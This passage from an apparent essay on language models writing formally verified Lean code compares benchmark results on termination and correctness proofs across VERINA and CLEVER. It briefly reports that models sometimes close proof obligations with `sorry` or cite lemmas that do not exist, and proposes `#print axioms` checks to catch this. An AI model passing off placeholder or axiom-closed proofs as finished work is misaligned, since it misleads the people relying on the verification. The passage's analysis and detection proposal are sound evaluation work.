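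| Claude 3.7 | 105 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98 | 9 | 63 |

The number of termination failures is probably well below the limit, because the last column also includes type errors and wrong answers. Even if termination caused every failure in that column, correctness proofs would still be the bigger obstacle. For o4-mini, 131 tasks had an acceptable implementation but no proof that it was correct. The only problem any model solved from start to finish was adding two integers, which doesn't involve recursion.

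VERINA's results are similar. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks on the first attempt, so termination obligations could have caused failure on at most 27.4%. It found a correctness proof for only 4.9%. Ye and colleagues raised the best proof rate to 20.1% by letting a model revise its proof up to 64 times.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. In the WybeCoder experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.1% of the VERINA tasks and 62.1% of the translated CLEVER tasks. The VERINA figure includes some tasks for which the model proved that no program could satisfy the specification. Every program it verified needed a valid measure for each loop, so a good model can usually handle termination on problems of this size. Gloeckle and colleagues also cite a result of 96.8% on VERINA from the AI company Harmonic, but they couldn't examine the solutions.

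We have less evidence about how often models use `sorry`. Gloeckle and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, search the records of earlier attempts for common mistakes. The problems it found included `sorry` and references to lemmas that don't exist, but the paper doesn't report how often each occurred or how many of the `sorry`s were in termination proofs. Revising the prompt raised GPT-5's success rate on VERINA from 53.4% to 58.7% with four attempts per task. Since many instructions changed at once, we can't tell how much the one about `decreasing` contributed.

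Better numbers should be easy to get. Lean has a distinct error message for failed termination proofs, and benchmarks that feed errors back to the model already have those messages. Counting them would show how often models fail to prove termination, including the cases where they fix it on the next attempt. One could also run `#print axioms` on each function, before looking at any theorem about it, to find obligations that a model closed with `sorry` or an axiom.
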